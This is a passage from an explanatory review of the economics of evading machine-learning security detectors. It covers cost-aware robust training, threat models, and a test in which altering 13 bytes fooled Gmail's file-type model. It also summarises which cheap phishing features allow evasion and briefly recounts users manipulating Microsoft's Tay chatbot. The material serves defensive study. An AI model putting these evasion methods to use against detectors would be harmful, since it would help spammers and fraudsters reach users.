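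In one model, the spammer has a budget for queries and another for the cost of changes to the message. If the cheapest evasion they find exceeds the budget for changes, they send the original message. This is a version of the cost-benefit rule in which the benefit is fixed in advance.

Li and Vorobeychik trained four types of classifier on emails from the Enron collection, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features. Engineers usually stop adding words once the error on ordinary test messages stops falling. When a simulated spammer responded to the filter, reaching the lowest error generally required more words than that, and letting the spammer substitute words made the errors larger. Ke and colleagues' later experiment with people was consistent with these results. A defender can count a group of substitute words as a single feature, so that swapping one for another has no effect on the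 filter, but this works only for substitutes the defender has thought of.

They also calculated which filter would do best after spammers had responded to it. This required knowing what each spammer wanted to send, so they treated every spam message in the training data as its sender's ideal message. This assumption is doubtful because spammers had probably written many of those messages with earlier filters in mind. If so, the data already contain some evasion, and the model measures the cost of further changes from the wrong starting point.

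Their 2018 method is simpler and works with any classifier. The defender simulates evasions of the current classifier, adds them to the training data, retrains and repeats the process.

### Training with a price list

Many security detectors use ensembles of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether an account has posted more than 1,000 tweets. Ordinary training picks the tests that best separate malicious from legitimate items in past data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, pick tests that still work after an attacker has changed the features in the most damaging way. Their method assumes the attacker can change a feature a lot if doing so costs little, but only slightly if it costs more.

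They tried this on links in tweets, with about 187,000 malicious and 236,000 legitimate examples. They rated the cost of raising and of lowering each of 25 features on a four-level scale from negligible to high. For a spammer, posting fewer tweets has a negligible cost, but posting more has a medium cost because a very active account attracts attention. Spreading each malicious page over more servers has a high cost because servers whose owners tolerate crime are expensive.

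Chen and colleagues trained 19 versions with different assumptions about prices and how far the attacker could shift the features. A simulated attacker with full knowledge of the classifier then looked for the cheapest way to evade it. The table shows some of the results, all measured with the same price list. The last column gives the average cost of evasion as a multiple of the cost after ordinary training.

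| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 1 |
| With prices, small shifts | 98.2% | 2.1% | 9.9 |
| With prices, moderate shifts | 96.5% | 4.1% | 10.6 |
| With prices, largest shifts | 93.9% | 9.6% | 3.4 |
| All features equally cheap, small shifts | 96.6% | 5.5% | 8.0 |
| All features equally cheap, large shifts | 91.9% | 12.0% | 15.6 |

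The version trained against small shifts seems a better choice than the one with the 10.6-fold increase that Chen and colleagues emphasise, because it costs almost as much to evade and has half the false positives. Preparing for a more powerful attacker did not reliably help. Training against the largest shifts gave a classifier that was cheaper to evade and wrongly flagged almost one legitimate link in ten. Training that ignored prices made evasion most expensive of all, but hardly anyone would use a classifier with 12% false positives. Training with the price list therefore makes evasion expensive with fewer mistakes on legitimate links.

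These multiples don't show whether any spammer would stop. If evasion cost a hundredth of a cent per link before the new training, it costs about a tenth of a cent afterwards, which may still be well below what the link earns.

#### Attackers who look at the profit

A fraudster would pay $20 to disguise a $2,000 payment but not a $15 one. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, therefore compare two kinds of attacker. One has the same budget for every item. The other goes ahead only if

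g − c ≥ τ,

where g is the gain from the item, c is the cost of the changes, and τ is the smallest profit that the attacker will accept. With τ = 0 this is close to the cost-benefit rule for a single item. The attacker can query the classifier beforehand, however, and so already knows that the evasion will work.

One of their datasets contained about 600,000 card transactions. They assumed that a fraudster could change the type of device for 10 cents, the email domain for 20 cents and the type of payment card for $20, and would gain the full amount of the payment. Against classifiers with no special training, a successful evasion earned an average of about $10 to $125, depending on the classifier. Nearly every fraud could get past the most vulnerable classifier, a neural network.

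Training against an attacker with a fixed budget worked if the defender guessed the budget correctly. If the defender prepared for a budget of $10 and the attacker had $1,000, the attacker still made a high profit. Fixed-budget training also worked poorly against a profit-seeking attacker in a second dataset, of about 300,000 home-loan applications, where one version increased the attacker's profit. It protects small and large loans equally, but the attacker cares most about the large ones. Training against a profit-seeking attacker helped against both kinds of attacker, and one version reduced the success rate of attacks on loans by 40% without reducing accuracy. The profits in the loan experiment are hard to take literally, because Kireev and colleagues counted the whole loan as the applicant's gain.

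They also tried hiding from the classifier every feature that the attacker could change. In a third dataset, of Twitter bots, this reduced accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so there was almost nothing for special training to improve. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% for card payments, and from 68.0% to 55.6% for loans, which is not much better than guessing. A defender should probably check how much the features an attacker can easily change contribute to accuracy before trying anything more elaborate.

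### When a defence is worth its cost

Making a classifier harder to evade usually makes it less accurate on ordinary items, so the defender must also weigh whether to do it. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, modelled this decision as a game in which each side has two options. They concluded that the most influential factor in practice might be the maximum number of adversarial examples.

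For example, suppose a hardened filter stops 80% of the disguised spam that would otherwise get through, but loses an extra 3,000 wanted messages a day. If losing a wanted message is as bad as delivering ten spam messages, hardening is worthwhile only if more than 37,500 disguised messages arrive each day. Otherwise, the provider should accept the evasion.

*On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024) extended the game to any number of options and measured some of the costs. The study combined three classifier architectures, two training methods and several versions of four attacks, giving 300 sets of results for accuracy, resistance to attack and the computation each side used. The attacker had full, partial or no knowledge of the classifier.

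Cheap attacks such as calculations that stop after a few steps and universal perturbations (single alterations that work on many different inputs) turned out to be sensible choices, although researchers had dismissed them as irrelevant in practice. For example, if a success is worth 20 cents, an attack that works 90% of the time and costs 10 cents earns 8 cents on average, while one that works 60% of the time and costs 1 cent earns 11 cents. A defender who tests only against the strongest attack may therefore be preparing for one that a profit-seeking attacker wouldn't choose.

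They also found that a rational defender would hide as much as possible about its systems. The costs they measured include computing but not human time, which can easily be the larger expense.

### The cheapest way past a phishing detector

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exact minimum evasion cost for individual phishing pages. It uses a public collection of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features that are marked as phishing, neutral or legitimate. The simulated phisher can only make features look more legitimate, and the cost of each change depends on how long it would take.

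| Type of feature | Examples | One step | From phishing to legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Link targets, security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Intermediate | Length of domain registration | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of the domain, traffic | 4 | 8 |

A change that the phisher can complete within a day counts as one unit, and a change that takes weeks counts as four. For each page, a search program tried combinations of changes, starting with the lowest total units, until one got the page past the detector.

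The researchers compared four types of classifier on 300 phishing pages that all four had detected. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test pages ranged from 93% to 97%. The median cost of evasion was 2 units for each, so the most accurate was no harder to evade than the least accurate. About three quarters of the pages could evade detection at a cost of 2 units or less, and nearly all could at 4 or less.

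Depending on the classifier, 82% to 96% of the changes involved only three features. The researchers name these features for only one classifier: where the page's links lead, where its forms send data, and the state of its security certificate, which phishers can get for free.

Removing only some of the cheap features did not raise the median cost of evasion. The researchers tried a set of eight features that emphasised infrastructure but still included the certificate. The median stayed at 2, and nearly every evasion began with the certificate. They then assumed that phishers could not make infrastructure look fully legitimate at any price. Under this assumption, 17–19% of the pages could no longer get past three of the four classifiers, but the median for the remaining pages was still 2.

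Allagan and colleagues express this as a cost floor. If at least half of the detected pages can pass with a single change at the lowest price, the median cost cannot exceed that price. This is true almost by definition, as they more or less admit, and it doesn't explain their main result, because only 31% of the pages could pass for one unit when the classifiers used all 30 features. The better evidence is that four quite different classifiers had the same median cost. A classifier that learned to give little weight to features that are cheap to change might do better.

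The price list also treats time as a cost. A months-old domain costs at least four units because a phisher cannot age one during a campaign that lasts a day or two. But for phishers who plan ahead, like those in Boulila and colleagues' study, infrastructure may be far cheaper than the model assumes. The website dataset is also old and lacks features that newer detectors use, such as how closely a page resembles a company's real site.

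### Where the prices come from

All these calculations depend on prices, hardly any of which come from what attackers paid. Lowd and Meek set the same price for every word in their spam test. Chen and colleagues set prices using their own judgement, and Allagan and colleagues used estimates of time. Kireev and colleagues looked up some prices on darknet markets, including $20 for a card and $10 for a SIM card, but invented the scenarios in which a fraudster would need these items.

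If all the prices are wrong by the same factor, the cheapest evasion stays the same but its cost changes. When Allagan and colleagues doubled the price of surface features, the median cost doubled to 4 and the same three features dominated. Such an error can still reverse a prediction about whether a phisher will evade. If a page that passes the detector is worth 3 units to the phisher, evasion is profitable at a cost of 2 but not at a cost of 4.

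Getting the order of the costs wrong is worse. In the three-word example, suppose the defender believes that removing "free" costs 6 when it costs 1. The defender will then expect spammers to remove "pills", at a cost of 5, and may prepare for that while the spammers remove "free" and "offer" for a total of 2.

Researchers have mostly tested small errors in the assumed prices. Allagan and colleagues varied each price at random by up to 20%, and the median stayed at 2 in all 50 trials. Treating the certificate as an intermediate feature raised the median from 2 to 3 for the set of eight features but made no difference for the full set, because other cheap changes were available. Chen and colleagues tested every classifier with four price lists. Evading one trained with a different list cost 10.4 times the ordinary amount, compared with 10.6 for the one trained with the list in the table above.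 It also had fewer false positives. This result is reassuring but limited, because the four lists put the features in much the same order. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) also report that their methods tolerate a wrong model of the attacker, though they too tested this on simulated attackers.

Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the need for correct estimates. They suggest that a defender can use a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a classifier that withstands an attacker with low costs will also withstand one with higher costs. This is sound if the training succeeds, but assuming lower costs means training the classifier against larger changes. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, training against the largest changes led to many more false positives and a classifier that was easier to evade.

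Defenders could replace some of the guesses with prices from test purchases, at least for things that attackers buy, such as accounts and phone verifications. But these prices can change within weeks, as they did after Twitter closed the merchants' accounts in 2013, and the defender would then have to retrain the classifier.

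## Whether to defend against the likely or the strongest attacker

In many of the models above, the attacker knows everything about the detector and has the skill to find the easiest way past it. Few spammers or fraudsters have both that knowledge and that skill. A defender with a limited budget can prepare for this worst-case attacker or spend the money on likelier ones. A defender's assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and strategy are called a threat model, and researchers disagree about how pessimistic it should be.

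### Threat models that count costs

Apruzzese and colleagues propose that every threat model should include costs for both sides. The defender starts by estimating what an attack would bring the attacker and what it would cost, since attacks with a high benefit and a low cost are the most likely. A simulation of the attack then gives the damage. They grade both only roughly, as high or low, but the usual way to combine them is

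risk = likelihood × damage.

The defender pays for a countermeasure only if it costs less than the risk it removes. If an attack would do $1 million of damage and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the risk is $10,000 a year, and a countermeasure that stops half of such attacks is worth at most $5,000 a year. Biggio and Roli recommended in 2018 that designers develop a countermeasure if a simulated attack has a relevant impact, but the newer proposal also takes into account how likely the attack is and how much the countermeasure costs.

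Apruzzese and colleagues add that attackers will not launch an attack that a simple rule can stop, even if the attack works at first. This claim seems too strong, because some attackers can make enough money before anyone writes the rule.

The choice also depends on whose losses the defender counts. A company that sells malware detectors often loses little when one fails, because its contract limits its liability or an insurer pays. It may even earn money if the customer hires it to repair the systems. A seller that counts only its own losses will therefore spend less on countermeasures than its customers would want.

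To find out how often researchers consider costs, Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning and defences against them. They included every paper they judged relevant from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021.

| Feature of the paper | Share |
|---|---|
| Considers only neural networks | 89% |
| Uses image data | 63% |
| Measures some kind of cost | 57% |
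| Studies evasion | 52% |
| Never mentions costs | 27% |
| Tests a real system | 20% |
| Concerns malware, phishing or network intrusion | 5% |

The 57% is generous because it includes papers that measured only the number of queries or a loss of accuracy. The reviewers highlight just three papers that priced an attack in money. In one, the main expense was a projector, and in the other two it was a few dollars' worth of queries. Researchers seem to be paying more attention, as the share of papers that measured a cost rose from under 30% in 2019 to over 60% in the following two years. But none of the papers tested a system like Facebook's, where outsiders cannot reliably see how the detector responded.

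Others had made this complaint before. Apruzzese and colleagues name a 2018 paper by Gilmer and others, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, as the closest to their own. That paper also tried to relate adversarial example research to real conditions, though mainly for image recognition.

### What Sophos and its critic disagreed about

In July 2022 Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of Sophos's AI team, explained on Twitter why resistance to adversarial examples was not one of the team's top priorities. Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher in the field, tended to agree, but thought an automated search through realistic changes to a malicious program could reveal blind spots in a complex detector. Konstantin Berlin, Saxe's colleague, asked why Sophos should prioritize this when many attacks that were more common already got past detectors.

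Biggio replied that the research made attackers' work harder and taught people that models do not learn what we expect. Berlin then bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Biggio answered that he and his colleagues had wanted to show that some designs were much less secure than others, and had never meant to beat a complete commercial product.

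Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides were right, but about different attackers. Berlin meant attacks at scale, whereas researchers often imagine someone who attacks rarely and quietly. Suppose a disguise costs $5,000 and works for three hours. A criminal who earns 50 cents per infected computer needs 10,000 additional infections in that time to recover the cost, so fast blocking ruins the business. It hardly affects someone who expects $1 million from breaking into a single company, because the disguise pays for itself if it raises the chance of success by half a percentage point.

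### When a robust model is not worth its price

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, advise most companies against building robust models, which an attacker cannot easily manipulate. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary items, and training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation.

They calculate how much accuracy a company can afford to give up. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of items that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on everything else. If all mistakes cost the same and training is free, the company breaks even when

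z = A · p.

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of items, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

The result changes a great deal if attacks do more harm than ordinary mistakes. If a successful attack costs r times as much, the same equation gives

z = r · A · p / (1 − p + r · p).

With r = 10, the company could give up 8.7 percentage points of accuracy instead of 0.95. But if only one item in 100,000 were an attack, it could give up less than a hundredth of a point. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan abroad where nobody can recover it. Their advice therefore depends on how common and how harmful attacks are, which the company often doesn't know.

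They support the advice with eight published cases, taken mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In four of them, they judged that a real attacker would not have achieved anything useful. In one of these, a printed sticker on a hat stopped a face-recognition system from identifying the wearer, but a person trying to avoid attention would be unlikely to wear it. In another, researchers copied a machine-translation model for one pair of languages, but copying the full service would have meant repeating the attack more than 5,000 times.

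In a third case, researchers used information that a spam filter made by Proofpoint added to emails to build an imitation of the filter. They then used the imitation to find messages that the original would let through. Raff and colleagues considered the risk low because the researchers had not attacked the other parts of the detection system. Their reasoning is plausible, but it assumes that the other parts would have caught the same messages.

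Two cases support the opposite view. In the first, fraudsters in China used stolen photos and faked video to pass a tax office's face check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. The fraudsters had an obvious motive, but in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have been a cheaper remedy than a better face-recognition model. In the second, researchers took apart an antivirus product from Cylance and found text that made it treat malicious files as harmless. Anyone could buy the product and do the same, so Raff and colleagues thought a robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

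Eight cases are too few to estimate how often such attacks make sense. Publication also skews the selection, because researchers publish attacks whether or not they would be profitable, while criminals who find a profitable one have good reason to keep it secret.

In the 2025 version, Raff and colleagues still argue that most applications may not immediately need robust models. But the 2023 version makes exceptions for governments, banks and suppliers whose models other companies build into their products. Many spam, phishing and fraud detectors fall under one of these exceptions. The researchers also expect attacking the model to eventually become the easiest option as companies fix their other weaknesses.

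### Secrecy and the test of Gmail

The oldest argument for assuming a knowledgeable attacker is Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, which holds that a cryptographic system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2019 guide by Carlini and others, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, among the works that recommend testing models against the worst case, but they think defences against less knowledgeable attackers also deserve study because such attackers are more likely. One of their reviewers agreed about attackers who can only query a detector, but not about defences that work only because nobody has found out what the defender is doing.

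Gmail's malware detector illustrates the problem well because part of it was public. Running every specialised scanner on every attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail first identifies a file's type and then sends it to a suitable scanner. One tool it used to identify file types was Magika, a neural network identical to the copy Google had released as open source.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, used gradients to alter files so that Magika misidentified their type but the files still worked. Changing 13 bytes was enough 90% of the time. With Google's permission, they then sent a disguised malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, and it arrived.

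That delivery needed favourable conditions. The researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and they also had to get it past other file-type checks. Some recipients' computers might not have opened the resulting file without help. Magika misclassified 90% of the files, but the share of malware that could have reached users is probably much lower.

Real attackers don't seem to compute gradients, and Nasr and colleagues accept the usual explanation that something else is nearly always easier. They argue that Gmail was an exception, because hiding malware from a specialised scanner is laborious, while misleading the model that picks the scanner took only a standard technique. If they are right, computing gradients took less effort, and an attacker weighing effort against reward would favour it. But they measured effort in bytes changed, which they admit is a poor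 guide to real effort, and they do not report that any criminal had used the method.

They then tried keeping a retrained copy of Magika private as a defence, which helped at first. An attacker who practised on one substitute model and changed 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time, but with more substitutes the success rate approached that of an attack on the public copy. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, and take this as a reason to worry less. The Gmail test suggests that such a figure may apply to attackers who stop early.

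Adversarial training, which adds altered files to the training data, lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it covered 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded almost every time.

The defence that Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model processes them, which adds less than a microsecond per file. An attacker who knew the method but not the key, and who trained 512 substitute models, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Someone who stole the key could do better, but Google could then retrain the model with a new key. Nasr and colleagues tested a very capable attacker, but they judged the defence by how much harder it made evasion. They wanted evasion to be hard enough that the model was no longer the weakest part of the system,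 not impossible.

### Costs that fall and attacks that nobody sees

Estimates of evasion cost can also go out of date. Phishing kits already spread tricks to people who could not have developed them, and language models make skilled work cheaper. The Gmail attack took a team of experts, but if somebody published a working tool, everyone else's fixed cost would be close to zero. Nasr and colleagues withheld their attack code for this reason.

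Berlin would answer that attackers who use the same tool leave shared traces, so a defender can block them all at once. Raff and colleagues similarly suggest retraining a model every few months so that old attacks stop working. Both remedies limit how many times a trick works, though the defender must notice the tool before blocking it.

Successful evasions are hard to notice because they look like legitimate items. A defender who estimates the likelihood of attacks from known incidents therefore leaves out the ones that worked best.

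A mail provider can check by auditing a random sample, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If it examines 3,000 delivered messages and finds none that are malicious, it can be 95% confident that the true share is below about one in 1,000. But if it delivers a million messages a day, as many as 1,000 malicious ones could still get through daily. The auditors must also be able to recognise a malicious message. Audits are therefore good at detecting mass evasion but likely to miss the rare, well-prepared attack that most worries advocates of worst-case testing.

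### Attackers who do not seek profit

Governments that spy on each other or interfere in elections can pay for attacks that would never make money. Researchers can include them in a cost-driven threat model only by guessing how much a government values success, and assuming a strong attacker may be more honest than inventing a number. Apruzzese and colleagues reply that even states have limited resources, and that researchers who assume unlimited ones should say so.

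Not every attacker without a profit motive is powerful, however. In 2016 Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post racist messages. They earned nothing from it, but it took few resources. Raff and colleagues point out that Microsoft could have prevented much of the damage by having people review what the chatbot learned before it went live.

### Whether the strongest test covers weaker attackers

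Another argument for worst-case testing is that a detector that withstands the strongest attacker should also withstand weaker ones. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) rely on this argument in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, which studies network intrusion detectors. They consider gradient-based attacks impractical against these detectors because outsiders can neither see nor query the model. They used the attacks anyway, reasoning that a design that survived them would be even more valuable under realistic conditions.

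In tests of about 2,200 configurations, the strongest attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against a small network with one hidden layer and 30 input features. Success rates exceeded 50% against larger networks with adversarial training.

However, elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of the small network's advantage to gradient masking, which means that the network's gradients are of little use to an attacker. Masking may not affect an attacker who changes traffic by guesswork, because guesswork doesn't require a gradient. They describe simple changes of this kind as the most practical attacks but did not test them, so their results may be weak evidence about the attackers they consider most likely. A worst-case test covers weaker attackers only if it includes the best attack, and a gradient-based attack may not be the best one against a model with masked gradients.

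### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build machine-learning systems mostly find little concern about attacks on their models. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several from 2020 to 2022. In a survey of 28 companies, most did not know how to respond to such attacks, and according to Raff and colleagues only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. In a 2022 interview study, a third of developers felt insecure about attacks, though most lacked the knowledge to protect their systems. In another study, practitioners asked about countermeasures generally responded, "Why do so?"

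This indifference could be a sound judgement about costs or a lack of knowledge, and the answers do not show which. Companies also have reason to doubt alarming forecasts. The consultancy Gartner predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve corrupted training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The handful of reports that Apruzzese and colleagues found in August 2022 gave little sign that such attacks had become that common.

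In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% said outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which an attacker needs to compute gradients directly. A larger share, 34.6%, said outsiders had access to the inputs, with or without access to the model. The next table compares the number of queries outsiders could make with the number needed in 11 published query-based evasion attacks.

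| Number of queries | Practitioners who allow it | Attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | About 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | About 16% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, because few systems set their query limit at the number most of the attacks need. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. Most of these attacks would be feasible against at least 24% of the systems.

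The survey is also only a rough guide to spam and fraud detection. About 14% of the participants' companies were in cybersecurity and 5% in finance or insurance. Also, anyone can send a message to a spam filter, even if its operator offers no official way to query it. However, Grosse and colleagues mention that practitioners in an earlier survey had reported real cases of evasion.

### One detector, two budgets

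Suppose a mail provider uses a public file-type model like Gmail's and has learned of the 13-byte attack. The success rates and the loss of accuracy below come from the Gmail test, and the other figures are invented. If criminals adopted the attack, they would send 1,000 disguised files a day for ten days before the provider noticed and stopped them. Each file that got through would do $50 of damage. For simplicity, every file that fools the model gets through. The total damage would be

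1,000 × 10 × 0.9 × $50 = $450,000.

The provider estimates a 5% chance of this attack in any year, so the expected loss is $22,500 a year. Budgeting for the worst case means treating the attack as certain, but still assuming the attacker doesn't know the provider's secret key.

| Measure | Price per year | Saved per year at a 5% chance | Saved if the attack is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scramble files with a secret key | $10,000 | $17,500 | $350,000 |
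| Also run every scanner on every file | $60,000 more | $5,000 more | $100,000 more |
| Adversarial training instead | $73,000 | At most $22,500 | Almost nothing if the attacker changes enough bytes |

Adversarial training is expensive because the provider handles a million attachments a day. A two-point drop in accuracy sends 20,000 more files a day to the wrong scanner, which costs $73,000 a year at one cent per file.

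Both budgets include the scrambling and reject the adversarial training. They differ on whether to run every scanner on every file. The 5% chance of the attack is a guess, but it doesn't have to be accurate. Scrambling is worth the money if the chance is above about 3%, and the additional scanning is worth it only above 60%, so any estimate between the two leads to the same purchases. The provider needed the worst-case test to calculate this because the test supplied the success rates.

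The time it takes to notice the attack matters more. If the provider needed 200 days instead of ten, the damage left after scrambling would be $2 million instead of $100,000. Even at a 5% chance of attack, the expected loss would be $100,000 a year, so the cost-driven budget would include the additional $60,000 of scanning. Before paying for that, the provider should find out what it would cost to notice such an attack sooner.
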